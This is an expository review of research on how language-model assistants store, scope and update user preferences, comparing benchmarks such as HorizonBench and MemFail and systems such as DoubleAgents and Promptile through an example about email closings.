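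In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) gave a model one stored preference and one request, and asked it to decide whether the preference should be ignored, inform part of the answer, or determine it. A language model wrote the preferences and requests, and people checked the 953 cases in the final test set. The instructions told the models to consider whether the preference applied. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

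| Who decided | Preference should be ignored | Preference should inform the answer | Preference should determine the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| people | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

People also found irrelevant preferences the hardest to handle, but the models did far worse than people. Feng and colleagues report that more capable models were worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, and they suspect that stronger models pay more attention to whatever is in their context and so are more influenced by it. The table only partly supports the reported trend. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5 7B, did worst of all.

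The pattern is clearer in a harder version of the task, where the model sees three to eight irrelevant preferences and must ignore them all. People managed this 75% of the time, Qwen2.5 7B 12%, GPT-4.1 8%, DeepSeek-V3 5% and GPT-5 never. Results from four models, none newer than August 2025, are weak evidence for a general law, but they do make it unwise to assume that a stronger model will fix the problem by itself.

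The researchers also had models write replies and sorted the mistakes into five types. The right-hand column shows what each might look like in the organizer's emails.

| Error type | What goes wrong | In a draft email |
| --- | --- | --- |
| filter bubble | the reply offers only what fits the preference, though general suggestions would also suit | every closing on offer is a variant of "Thanks" |
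| redundant information | the reply gives both personal and general suggestions when the user needs one | the draft comes in a friendly and a formal version |
| under-personalization | the reply ignores a preference that applies | Jack gets "Best regards" again |
| low feasibility | the preference makes the suggestion impractical | a letter of condolence ends "Thanks!" |
| verbose generation | the reply repeats itself or restates the preference | "Since you like short closings, I have..." |

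Filter bubbles and redundant information were common errors, and under-personalization was rare. A judge, GPT-4.1, rated how much the errors harmed the reply, from 0 to 5, and its ratings agreed closely with those of two people (0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). In a comparison with several stored preferences, the average severity was 3.53 with a plain prompt and 3.58 when the prompt also told the model to judge whether each preference applied. On a set of real failures from a commercial assistant, that instruction raised severity from 1.90 to 3.27 and lowered the share of preferences handled correctly from 55% to 24%.

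A method from Feng and colleagues did better by working backwards from the request to the user's intention. For each possible intention, the model predicts how someone with that intention would have phrased the request and compares the prediction with what the user wrote. Suppose a user who likes strong rhythms asks for audio to fall asleep to. Someone who wanted their usual music would be unlikely to mention sleep. The model also ranks the intentions by how plausible they are given the stored preferences, and picks the one with the best combined rank.

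This is Bayes' rule again, with ranks in place of probabilities. Severity fell to 2.49 on the benchmark and to 1.07 on the real failures, and the method resolved about 80% of the real failures. But on the benchmark it got every preference right in only 24% of cases. The method could suit writing assistants, since a request to "write a careful letter to the dean" already contains a hint about the closing.

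### Preferences that stop short

Models also make the opposite mistake. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) invented 100 users, each with ten preferences that appear in their conversations and three more that never appear but follow from the same reasons. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics may also want natural cleaning products. Seven models answered requests that touched on these preferences, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on whether it showed awareness of the preference, fitted it and was useful.

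All seven models did worse on preferences they had to extend from stated ones than on the stated ones themselves. Adding a one-sentence reminder to review the user's past preferences helped. With the reminder, five of the models scored higher on extended preferences than they had on stated ones without it, so they had partly been failing to recall preferences at all. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still scored lower. Guo and colleagues ran each test once.

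The scores are hard to interpret because a language model assigned each user's extended preferences. A real person might buy such cosmetics because of a skin condition and have no view on floor cleaner. A model that applied the preference only to cosmetics would be marked wrong on this benchmark even though it was right about that person. The test is therefore fair only if the user's reason is known, and an edit doesn't include one. If the organizer dropped "Best regards" because it sounds cold, the assistant should avoid "Kind regards" too, but if the organizer wanted to thank Jack for a favour, "Kind regards" is fine in emails that contain no request.

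Scores also fell as users expressed their preferences less directly. In the least direct kind, users never state a preference but reveal it through their experiences over several conversations. This kind most resembles a series of edits.

Feng and colleagues found that models overuse preferences, while Guo and colleagues found that models neglect them, probably because the two studies put the preferences in different places. Feng and colleagues stated the preference briefly and explicitly, right beside the request. In most of the tests by Guo and colleagues, the model had to find the preference and piece it together from a history of about 37,000 tokens or more. The experiment with Metheny fits this explanation, because the same preference dominated the answers when a memory system supplied it but had no visible effect when it was inside a long history.

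Models apparently use what is stated in the prompt and overlook what they have to infer. If so, CIPHER mainly risks overuse, because it puts its phrases straight into the prompt. No general instruction would then fix both overuse and neglect. Prompting models to attend to stored preferences helped in one study, but prompting them to question those preferences did not help in the other.

### Conditions lost in storage

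A model can't respect the scope of a preference if the stored version leaves that scope out. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests memory systems for this. In one task, a short essay mentions that a character called Sylas draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation. The model is then asked whether he would draw one now, after meditating quietly. If the memory system shortened the sentence to "Sylas draws elaborate maps", the model will answer wrongly, however capable it is. In the harder version, the behaviour, the condition and the link between them are in three separate sentences. An edit log is more like the harder version, because the recipient's rank may be in one place and the change to the closing in another.

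Another task checks whether systems mistake compatible preferences for contradictions. In separate conversations, a user mentions wearing a fedora for a classic touch, a beanie on cold days and a bucket hat on sunny weekends, then asks what to pack for a week of mixed weather. The right answer includes all three hats, but some systems compare each new entry with the old ones and may overwrite an earlier preference with a later one. If an organizer signs off with "Thanks" to Jack and "Best regards" to the dean, a system could lose one of the two preferences in the same way.

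Garg and colleagues tested four memory systems, and none did best at everything. One that stores facts as a graph of linked entries did well on conditional preferences but very poorly on coexisting ones, while Mem0, which stores short separate facts, showed the opposite pattern. Retrieving more memories or using a stronger model inside the memory system helped little and sometimes made results worse.

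### Changes of mind

A system that never overwrites anything avoids the problem with the hats but keeps preferences the user has given up. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) test whether models notice such changes. They point out that real conversations can't establish the correct answers, because the same history is consistent with several sequences of preferences. They therefore decide what each user wants at every point, then generate the conversations from those preferences.

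Each of the 360 simulated users has about six months of conversations with an assistant, roughly 163,000 tokens. The preferences are linked, so a change in diet can affect the choice of restaurant. Many concern how the assistant should write, which makes them more relevant to drafting than tastes in food or music. From time to time a life event occurs, such as a promotion or a diagnosis, and it has a 0.15 probability of changing two to five related preferences. A short conversation then mentions the event but not the new preferences, which may appear in later conversations.

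In the paper's example, a restaurant owner going through a breakup likes the assistant to encourage her with stories and images. After a fire at the restaurant and a national award, she prefers steps she can act on. On the eve of a radio debate, she asks for "a confidence jolt", and the model has to choose among five replies. The correct reply is a three-step plan. Another is a story, which would have been correct in September, when she still preferred stories.

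The 0.15 comes from a study of real people, which is unusual for a benchmark of this kind. Over 13 weeks, 160 participants described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated, on a seven-point scale, six preferences it might affect. They rated the same six again two weeks later. Of the 470 events that took place or were underway, 17.5% coincided with a change of at least three points in two to five of the six ratings.

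Some of these moves were probably noise, because the repeat studies found that people change their answers over two weeks even when nothing has happened. A looser threshold of one point would raise the figure to 69.6%. The calibration leaves out planned events that fell through. Comparing them with events that happened would show how much of the change the events explain. Most participants were under 40 and worked in data annotation or AI training.

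The benchmark contains 4,245 questions, and 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered them with the full history in the prompt. The table gives the share of correct answers for a few of the models.

| Model | Preference unchanged | Preference changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the 25 | 54.8% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.3% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 23.9% |
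| GPT-5 | 15.4% | 12.2% |
| average of all 25 | 27.9% | 25.1% |

Random guessing would give 20%. Models can score lower because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had all answered wrongly without the history, which favours questions with tempting wrong answers. This filter also guards against a weakness that Guo and colleagues found in multiple-choice tests, where a model can pick out the right option without any information about the user.

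Every model did worse when the preference had changed, but by less than three points on average, so most of the difficulty lies in working out what the user wants at all. When the models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, slightly more than the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options. The excess varied across the three language models that had generated the histories and questions. The share was 38.2% on questions from OpenAI's o3 and about 25% on questions from the other two. On these figures alone, the case that models stick to old preferences would be weak.

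A second experiment strengthens the evidence. For 200 questions, Li and colleagues cut the history to a median of 5,300 tokens, keeping only the conversations that showed the old preference, the life event and any later sign of the new preference. Two newer models, which weren't among the 25, scored no better with this shorter history than with the full one. GPT-6 Astra got 27.0% right and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, and roughly half of their wrong answers were the outdated reply.

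The researchers then added one sentence to the conversation about the life event. In it, the user says that their preference has changed and names the new one. This raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22.0 points, to 49.0%, and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11.0 points, to 69.0%. A paraphrase that conveyed the new preference without naming it worked about as well. So the models often failed to infer a change from the evidence in the conversation, but did better when the user stated it. GPT-6 Astra still missed about half of the questions after the user had told it the answer, so failing to notice the change can't be its only problem.

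People did much better on a related task. Three annotators saw the old preference, what the user said about the event and five possible preferences, and the majority picked the intended one for 52 of 60 items (86.7%). Their task was easier because they chose between named preferences instead of finished replies, and because seeing an old preference next to a dramatic event suggests that something changed. Still, the result indicates that a reader could infer most of the changes.

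Two further results concern methods like CIPHER that look up past evidence by similarity. When Li and colleagues replaced the full history with the ten passages that best matched the question, all five models they tried did worse. A common search method that matches words found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, while picking passages at random found it for 22.1%. Similarity search can miss this evidence because a conversation about a fire, for example, doesn't resemble a request for encouragement.

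Repeating the new preference didn't help much either. It appeared more often than the old one in most of the histories, but on the questions from two of the three generators, the models were more accurate when the old preference appeared more often (29.2% against 21.5%, and 34.4% against 20.8%). So a language model can't be relied on to count the old evidence it reads, and a system with evidence thresholds would have to count it outside the model.

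### An edit that contradicts an earlier one

Changes of mind are easier to detect in HorizonBench's histories than in an edit log, because its users don't make slips or exceptions and each change follows an event that the history mentions. Suppose an assistant has learned to end every letter with "Thanks", and the organizer changes it to "Best regards" in a letter to the dean. The organizer may no longer like "Thanks", may want "Best regards" for deans, or may have reworded the closing for no reason, and the letter may not mention a cause.

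The earlier method gives rough estimates of this, using the same invented rates. The chance of the edit is 80% if the organizer wants "Best regards" in that email and 5% otherwise. The starting probabilities are also invented. A change of mind gets 0.02, because it is rare on any given day, and an exception for this kind of recipient gets 0.10. The last two columns show what happens if the next email goes to Jack and the assistant again drafts "Thanks".

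| Explanation | Before | After the dean's letter | If Jack's "Thanks" also becomes "Best regards" | If Jack's "Thanks" stays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| still wants "Thanks" everywhere, and the edit was noise | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| wants "Best regards" for recipients like the dean | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| now wants "Best regards" everywhere | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.03 |

After the dean's letter, "Thanks" is still right for Jack with a probability of 0.89. For another dean, "Best regards" is right with a probability of 0.69, just above the 0.67 threshold for acting in the earlier example. A memory system that replaces the old entry with the newest edit would get Jack's email wrong most of the time. One that relies on the older and larger body of evidence would probably use the wrong sign-off for the next dean.

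An email to the kind of recipient the first preference came from would best separate a change of mind from an exception. More letters to deans would only help to rule out noise. As in the earlier calculation, the last column probably gives too much weight to an untouched draft. The assistant also can't choose when the organizer writes to people like Jack. If that happens only at the start of each term, the assistant may have to wait months to find out whether the preference has changed.

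## How working systems decide what to remember and when to ask

After the organizer's letter to the dean, an assistant can ask whether they still want "Thanks" as the closing for Jack, instead of waiting for the next email to him. But questions take the organizer's time, and asking after every edit would soon annoy them more than the wrong closings did. Designers of working systems have had to choose which changes to record silently and which to ask about.

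### Recording edits and asking about surprises

DoubleAgents, the seminar assistant that Long and colleagues built, logs a summary of each style edit without asking the user, even if the user has made that edit only once. In the paper's walkthrough, an organizer called Lee revises his first invitation by changing the date format and adding that his advisor recommended the speaker. The next draft, to a different professor, uses Lee's date format. The recommendation should stay out of the log because it is a fact about one speaker, and the system has an instruction to ignore content edits.

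An entry in the log has no fixed scope or expiry date. GPT-4o, which drafts the emails, receives the log with the advice to adopt past style edits where needed and to "be smart on whether they are the correct people to do so". GPT-4o therefore judges the scope of an entry each time it writes a draft, and its judgment could differ between two drafts on the same day. The drafting prompt also contains fixed style rules, including one to open with "Dear" and the speaker's name. If an organizer changes "Dear Jack" to "Hi Jack", the resulting entry conflicts with that rule, and the prompt doesn't specify which takes precedence.

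DoubleAgents asks questions about events instead of edits. It works from a list of policies, which are plain-language rules such as following up after two working days without a reply. A separate step checks each speaker's reply and alerts the user if no policy covers it. When a professor asks to speak by Zoom, the system asks the user, Lee, whether to agree. He types "Zoom is allowed", and the system answers her and adds a policy that allows Zoom whenever a speaker requests it, so it won't ask him about this again.

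So one answer about one professor becomes a rule for everybody. Lee may have agreed because the professor was hard to get, and he might still want fellow students to come in person. In another example from the paper, the organizer turns down a Zoom request because the audience may be large, but the matching example policy is only that remote participation isn't preferred, with no mention of audience size. The user can at least read, change and delete policies in an on-screen panel, while Long and colleagues describe no such panel for the log of style edits.

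The check was tested on 100 replies written by GPT-5, half of which called for a question. GPT-4o classified 93% correctly when it had examples and the current policies, 88% with examples alone and 79% with neither. The test measures whether the system recognizes a new situation, not whether the policy it writes afterwards has the right scope.

Ten people aged 21 to 30 then used DoubleAgents on two consecutive days, scheduling four simulated speakers each time. From the first day to the second, their average rating of how well the policies and templates matched their values rose from 5.50 to 6.12 out of 7, and reported effort fell from 3.20 to 1.88 (p = 0.054). By the end, they were more comfortable with the system drafting emails (about 6.8) than sending them unchecked (about 4.3). Comfort with unchecked sending didn't change significantly for emails asking a speaker to clarify something.

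These results don't isolate the effect of learning from edits. Everyone used the learning version on both days, so some of the improvement may come from practice, and the participants had also supplied email templates in their own style. The paper reports ratings rather than counts of edits, and it doesn't measure how often the system learned a preference the user didn't have.

Two organizers also used the system for three real events, inviting 6 to 11 speakers each time over 4 to 12 days. They first rehearsed for at least two hours with simulated versions of the real invitees, and they approved every action before it went out. One of them kept adjusting tone and formality during the deployment and found that more rehearsal was necessary because "real life is super complex". Because they approved each email, the organizers could have corrected a wrongly learned closing before any speaker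 saw it.

### Confirming a preference before each use

The video assistant in *Designing with Cinematic Language* is more cautious, because it asks the user before applying anything it has learned. It generates short clips from a reference image and a described effect. When the user chooses between two options, the system records the context, the aspect of the shot, both options and which one the user chose. For example, a user who wants to convey loneliness in an image of a lone person in a large space might choose negative space over a centred composition. The system then records that this user prefers negative space to centring for that effect in that kind of image.

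A writing assistant could record an edit in the same form, as a preference for "Thanks" over "Best regards" when closing a first request to a peer. This record wouldn't apply to greetings or show whether the organizer would accept "Kind regards". CIPHER's phrase "prefers short, friendly closings" is broader and covers other closings too, based on the same evidence.

The system can reuse a preference only after the user has made consistent choices in comparable contexts, though the paper doesn't give the number required. When the user starts a new clip with a similar effect and image, the system ranks the relevant preferences by fit and supporting evidence, then suggests the best ones. The user confirms or dismisses each suggestion for that clip only. If the system counts these confirmations as evidence, quick clicks could make a weak preference look well supported, much as unedited drafts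 do in CIPHER.

Six experts (three film professionals and three people who make images and video with AI) created five clips each. The researchers then made two videos from each of six new images for every expert, one with the expert's learned preferences and one without. The experts didn't know which was which. The paper reports a preference match of 77.8%, which would be 28 of 36 comparisons if the figure counts how often they chose the version with their preferences. Choosing at random would give 18 on average.

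In the other eight comparisons, the expert did not prefer the result of applying what the system had learned. This is the study's closest measure of how often preferences were wrongly applied, but it is a rough one, because two videos of the same scene can differ in quality for unrelated reasons. The experts also didn't operate the system in this phase, so they couldn't dismiss bad suggestions, and the study can't show how many of the eight failures the confirmation step would have prevented.

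Asking users to confirm a preference makes more sense for video than for email, because generating a clip takes a while and a wrong camera angle means generating it again. For the organizer, clicking to confirm "Thanks" in every email would take about as long as typing it.

### Letting users remove what doesn't fit

*Promptile* also shows users the preferences it finds, but it inserts them directly into the text and lets users remove them. It works with people's requests to a chatbot, so the edits are to the user's own past wording, not an assistant's draft. A language model picks out reusable fragments, such as "no more than fifty words", from an exported chat history. It keeps requests that are clear in context and that either worked or improved as the user refined them, and it is supposed to drop one-off instructions. That criterion came from interviews with nine ChatGPT users, one of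 whom said that a prompt that performs poorly isn't worth saving.

The tool then ranks fragments for each new request by

$$S = 0.3\,S_{\text{chat}} + 0.7\,S_{\text{input}},$$

where $S_{\text{chat}}$ measures similarity to the conversation so far and $S_{\text{input}}$ similarity to what the user is typing. Each is the average of two similarities, one to the fragment itself and one to the context it came from. The second matters for something like a closing. "End with 'Thanks'" has little in common with a request for an email about seminar dates, but the earlier request it came from has a lot in common with it.

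The tool displays up to 15 of the fragments it finds and inserts a filtered selection into the text box. If it ranked a fragment lower in contexts where the user often removes it, it could learn where a preference applies. For example, a user who kept removing "Thanks" from letters to deans would lower its rank for deans but not for peers. But a fragment that dropped off the list could no longer regain its rank through use, so a user who returned to an old habit would have to type it again.

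Nine people checked the tool's judgments about which of their prompts contained a reusable preference and found that 91% were correct. In some of the errors, the tool invented a lasting preference from a layout that suited a single question. One participant asked for the factors affecting donations in a particular paper, with how each was defined and measured, and the tool stored a preference for listing factors one by one with name, definition and measurement. Another asked for the core disputes in two legal cases, and the tool stored a preference for summarizing cases separately and in parallel.

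In the main study, 16 students each read two papers about the same novel, one with *Promptile* and one with ordinary ChatGPT, for 15 minutes per paper. With *Promptile* they typed an average of 51 characters instead of 92 (p = 0.015) and rated their own performance higher, 5.38 out of 7 against 4.50, but they spent slightly longer on each prompt, 146 seconds against 137. Fifteen of the 16 changed at least one suggested fragment. On average they reused 4.85 fragments per task and deleted 1.24.

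The deletions suggest that fragments often came up in the wrong place, and that people will remove them when they can see them. But each student used the tool for only one session, so the rules about repeated rewriting and removal had no time to take effect. The introduction also claims results on a large public collection of conversations, but the body doesn't report them.

The students' ordinary accounts had ChatGPT's memory feature switched on, which carries information from one conversation to the next. According to *Promptile*, users can delete memories, turn the feature off or hold a temporary chat. These controls let users remove or avoid memories, but users have to notice for themselves that something is wrong. The experiment doesn't measure what the memory contributed, since nobody used ChatGPT without it. The tool's advantage may come from showing fragments on screen rather than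 from choosing better ones.

| System | What creates an entry | Where it applies | How it ends | What the user sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long and colleagues, style edits | one edit to format or style | wherever the drafting model judges it suitable | no rule described | the resulting draft |
| Long and colleagues, policies | one answer about an event no policy covers | all later events of that kind | the user deletes or rewrites it | a list of policies |
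| *Designing with Cinematic Language* | consistent choices in comparable contexts | similar effect and image, if the user confirms | contrary choices persist | each suggestion before use |
| *Promptile* | a past request that worked or that the user refined | similar requests | frequent removal lowers its rank | each fragment, ready to delete |

### Which question separates "always" from "only here"

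None of these systems asks the user how broadly an edit should apply. After the organizer's first change to "Thanks", the obvious question, "Do you prefer 'Thanks'?", is nearly useless because an honest organizer would say yes whether the preference is lasting, specific to this kind of recipient, or only for that day. The answer leaves the odds of a lasting preference against a recipient-specific one at 2 to 3, the same as after the edit.

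A better question is "Should emails to professors end with 'Thanks' too?", because the explanations predict different answers. If the organizer answers honestly, only a lasting preference leads to a yes. A no rules out a lasting preference and raises the probability of a recipient-specific need from 0.44 to 0.62. The second email provided the same comparison, but asking means the assistant doesn't have to wait for the organizer to write to a professor.

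The assistant can learn more from one interruption by offering choices. It could ask whether to use "Thanks" in all emails, in emails to peers or only in this one. It could also offer "it doesn't matter", because some people will otherwise pick a scope they don't care about. The question also needs room for a typed answer, since none of these options would fit an organizer who writes "Thanks" only when asking for a favour.

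Once the assistant has a history with a user, its question has to allow for the user having changed their mind. After the letter to the dean, the assistant could ask whether to use "Best regards" only for deans or for everyone from now on. It would keep "Thanks" for Jack in the first case and replace it in the second.

### When a question is worth the interruption

The threshold for acting on a belief also gives a rule for asking. As before, the user wants the preference with probability $p$, a right guess saves $b$ tokens and a wrong one costs $c$. An assistant that asked and got an honest answer would apply the preference only when the user wanted it and save $pb$ on average. If it would otherwise have held back, the whole $pb$ is a gain. If it would otherwise have applied the preference, the gain is the avoided mistakes, $(1-p)c$. The question is therefore worth

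$$\min\{\,pb,\ (1-p)c\,\}$$

tokens of editing, and it pays when this exceeds the effort of answering. The value is highest when $p$ sits exactly at the threshold $c/(b+c)$, where the assistant has no reason to prefer acting to holding back.

If a correct "Thanks" saves 5 tokens and a wrong one loses 10, asking before the next email to a peer ($p$ = 0.73) is worth 2.7 tokens, and asking before an email to a professor ($p$ = 0.29) is worth 1.5. Reading a question and clicking an answer probably takes more effort than either question saves. Even if a wrong "Thanks" lost 50 tokens, asking before the email to the professor would still be worth only 1.5, because the assistant can avoid that loss without asking by keeping "Best regards".

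Asking makes more sense when the assistant has no safe option and a wrong guess either way would mean a lot of editing. In Gao and colleagues' summaries, a wrong guess about style added about 160 tokens of editing and a right one saved more. If two styles are equally likely, asking therefore saves about 80 tokens on average, far more than the user needs to answer. An assistant might reasonably ask whether the funder's report should be in bullet points but never ask about a sign-off.

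The formula covers only one document. The user's answer to a question will help with later documents too, but so would their next edit, which doesn't interrupt them. Asking saves more in the long run if the user tends to leave mistakes uncorrected.

### Clarifying before acting and correcting afterwards

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) compares asking with learning from corrections. Its agent stores short notes about each user. Given an ambiguous request such as "bring me my favourite drink", the agent searches the notes and asks a question if it finds nothing relevant. It then acts, and the user corrects it if the result is wrong. In the paper's example, Kate says on the first day that she likes Coke. On the second day she is sleepy, the agent brings her Coke, and she says she prefers tea when sleepy. On the third day the agent follows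 its notes and brings tea, but by then she wants coffee.

Only the first day's problem is one that the agent could have recognized in advance. On the other two days its notes already held an answer, so it had no reason to ask. Corrections are the only thing that helps there, and Liang and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. Suppose a user makes $T$ requests and changes their mind $K$ times, and the agent is in real doubt about a share $\gamma$ of the requests. In those cases it asks $k$ questions with $m$ possible answers each. An agent that also learns from corrections then makes, on average, at most

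$$K + \gamma T m^{-k}$$

mistakes. The first term allows one mistake after each change of mind, and the second shrinks because a well-chosen question leaves at most $1/m$ of the probability on wrong actions. With 100 requests, 3 changes of mind, 20 doubtful requests and one four-way question each time, the limit is 3 + 5 = 8 mistakes. By contrast, an agent that always thinks it knows the answer and ignores corrections can average 25 mistakes in 100 after a single change of mind at an unpredictable moment.

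The proof assumes that answers are honest and that one correction reveals everything the agent needs until the next change. A silent edit like the one in the dean's letter reveals much less.

The experiments used two sets of simulated users. In the first, 40 users asked a household or office robot to fetch or store things, and what they wanted depended on circumstances. Alex, for example, wants black coffee normally, herbal tea when drowsy and ice-cold water when dehydrated. In the second, 20 users asked an agent to buy a product, and the agent had to choose one of three or decline them all. Even one unacceptable feature ruled a product out. After a learning phase, the agent took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed every user's preferences and repeated the learning phase and the test. The agent could ask at most one question per task. The table gives the share of test tasks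 the agent got right, with GPT-4o as the agent.

| Agent | Robot, first test | Robot, after the change | Shopping, first test | Shopping, after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| asks before acting only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| learns from corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

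Most of the improvement came from corrections. Adding questions raised the scores by 0.5 to 3.4 points, and some of those differences are within the margin of error. Liang and colleagues repeated the tests with two other pairings of models for the agent and the user. The agent that used both questions and corrections outscored the agent that used corrections alone in all twelve comparisons, by 0.2 to 7.2 points. The benefit of asking was clearer early in learning, when the agents that asked made fewer mistakes on their first attempts.

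The robot that asked but ignored corrections did worst. It got 35.7% right after the change, less than a robot with no memory. Its notes were out of date, and because it had notes it seldom asked. In shopping, the same agent improved after the change, from 34.4% to 56.0%, and every agent with a memory did better on the second shopping test than on the first. The paper doesn't explain this, so the shopping figures are weak evidence of how well the agents coped with the change.

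*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* supports the case for asking users a few questions. It describes an agent that infers a user's preferences from a short conversation and applies them to ambiguous tasks of kinds it hasn't met before. The paper reports better results than existing methods on three datasets.

The simulated users in the robot and shopping tests were unusually helpful. They corrected every mistake during the learning phases and never gave a mistaken correction, a case that Liang and colleagues say their agent doesn't handle. The robot's users also explained themselves. To tell a change of mind from an exception, one of the agent's prompts has a language model look for phrases such as "but now" or "used to like", and treat "I like X when tired" as a condition. Someone who changes "Thanks" to "Best regards" and sends the letter writes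 neither kind of phrase.

A writing assistant could ask the user for the missing words. But an agent that asks only when its notes are empty wouldn't ask, because its notes already contain a preference for "Thanks" by the time of the dean's letter. It would need a second trigger, such as an edit that reverses a stored preference, and the same formula for deciding whether the answer is worth interrupting the user.
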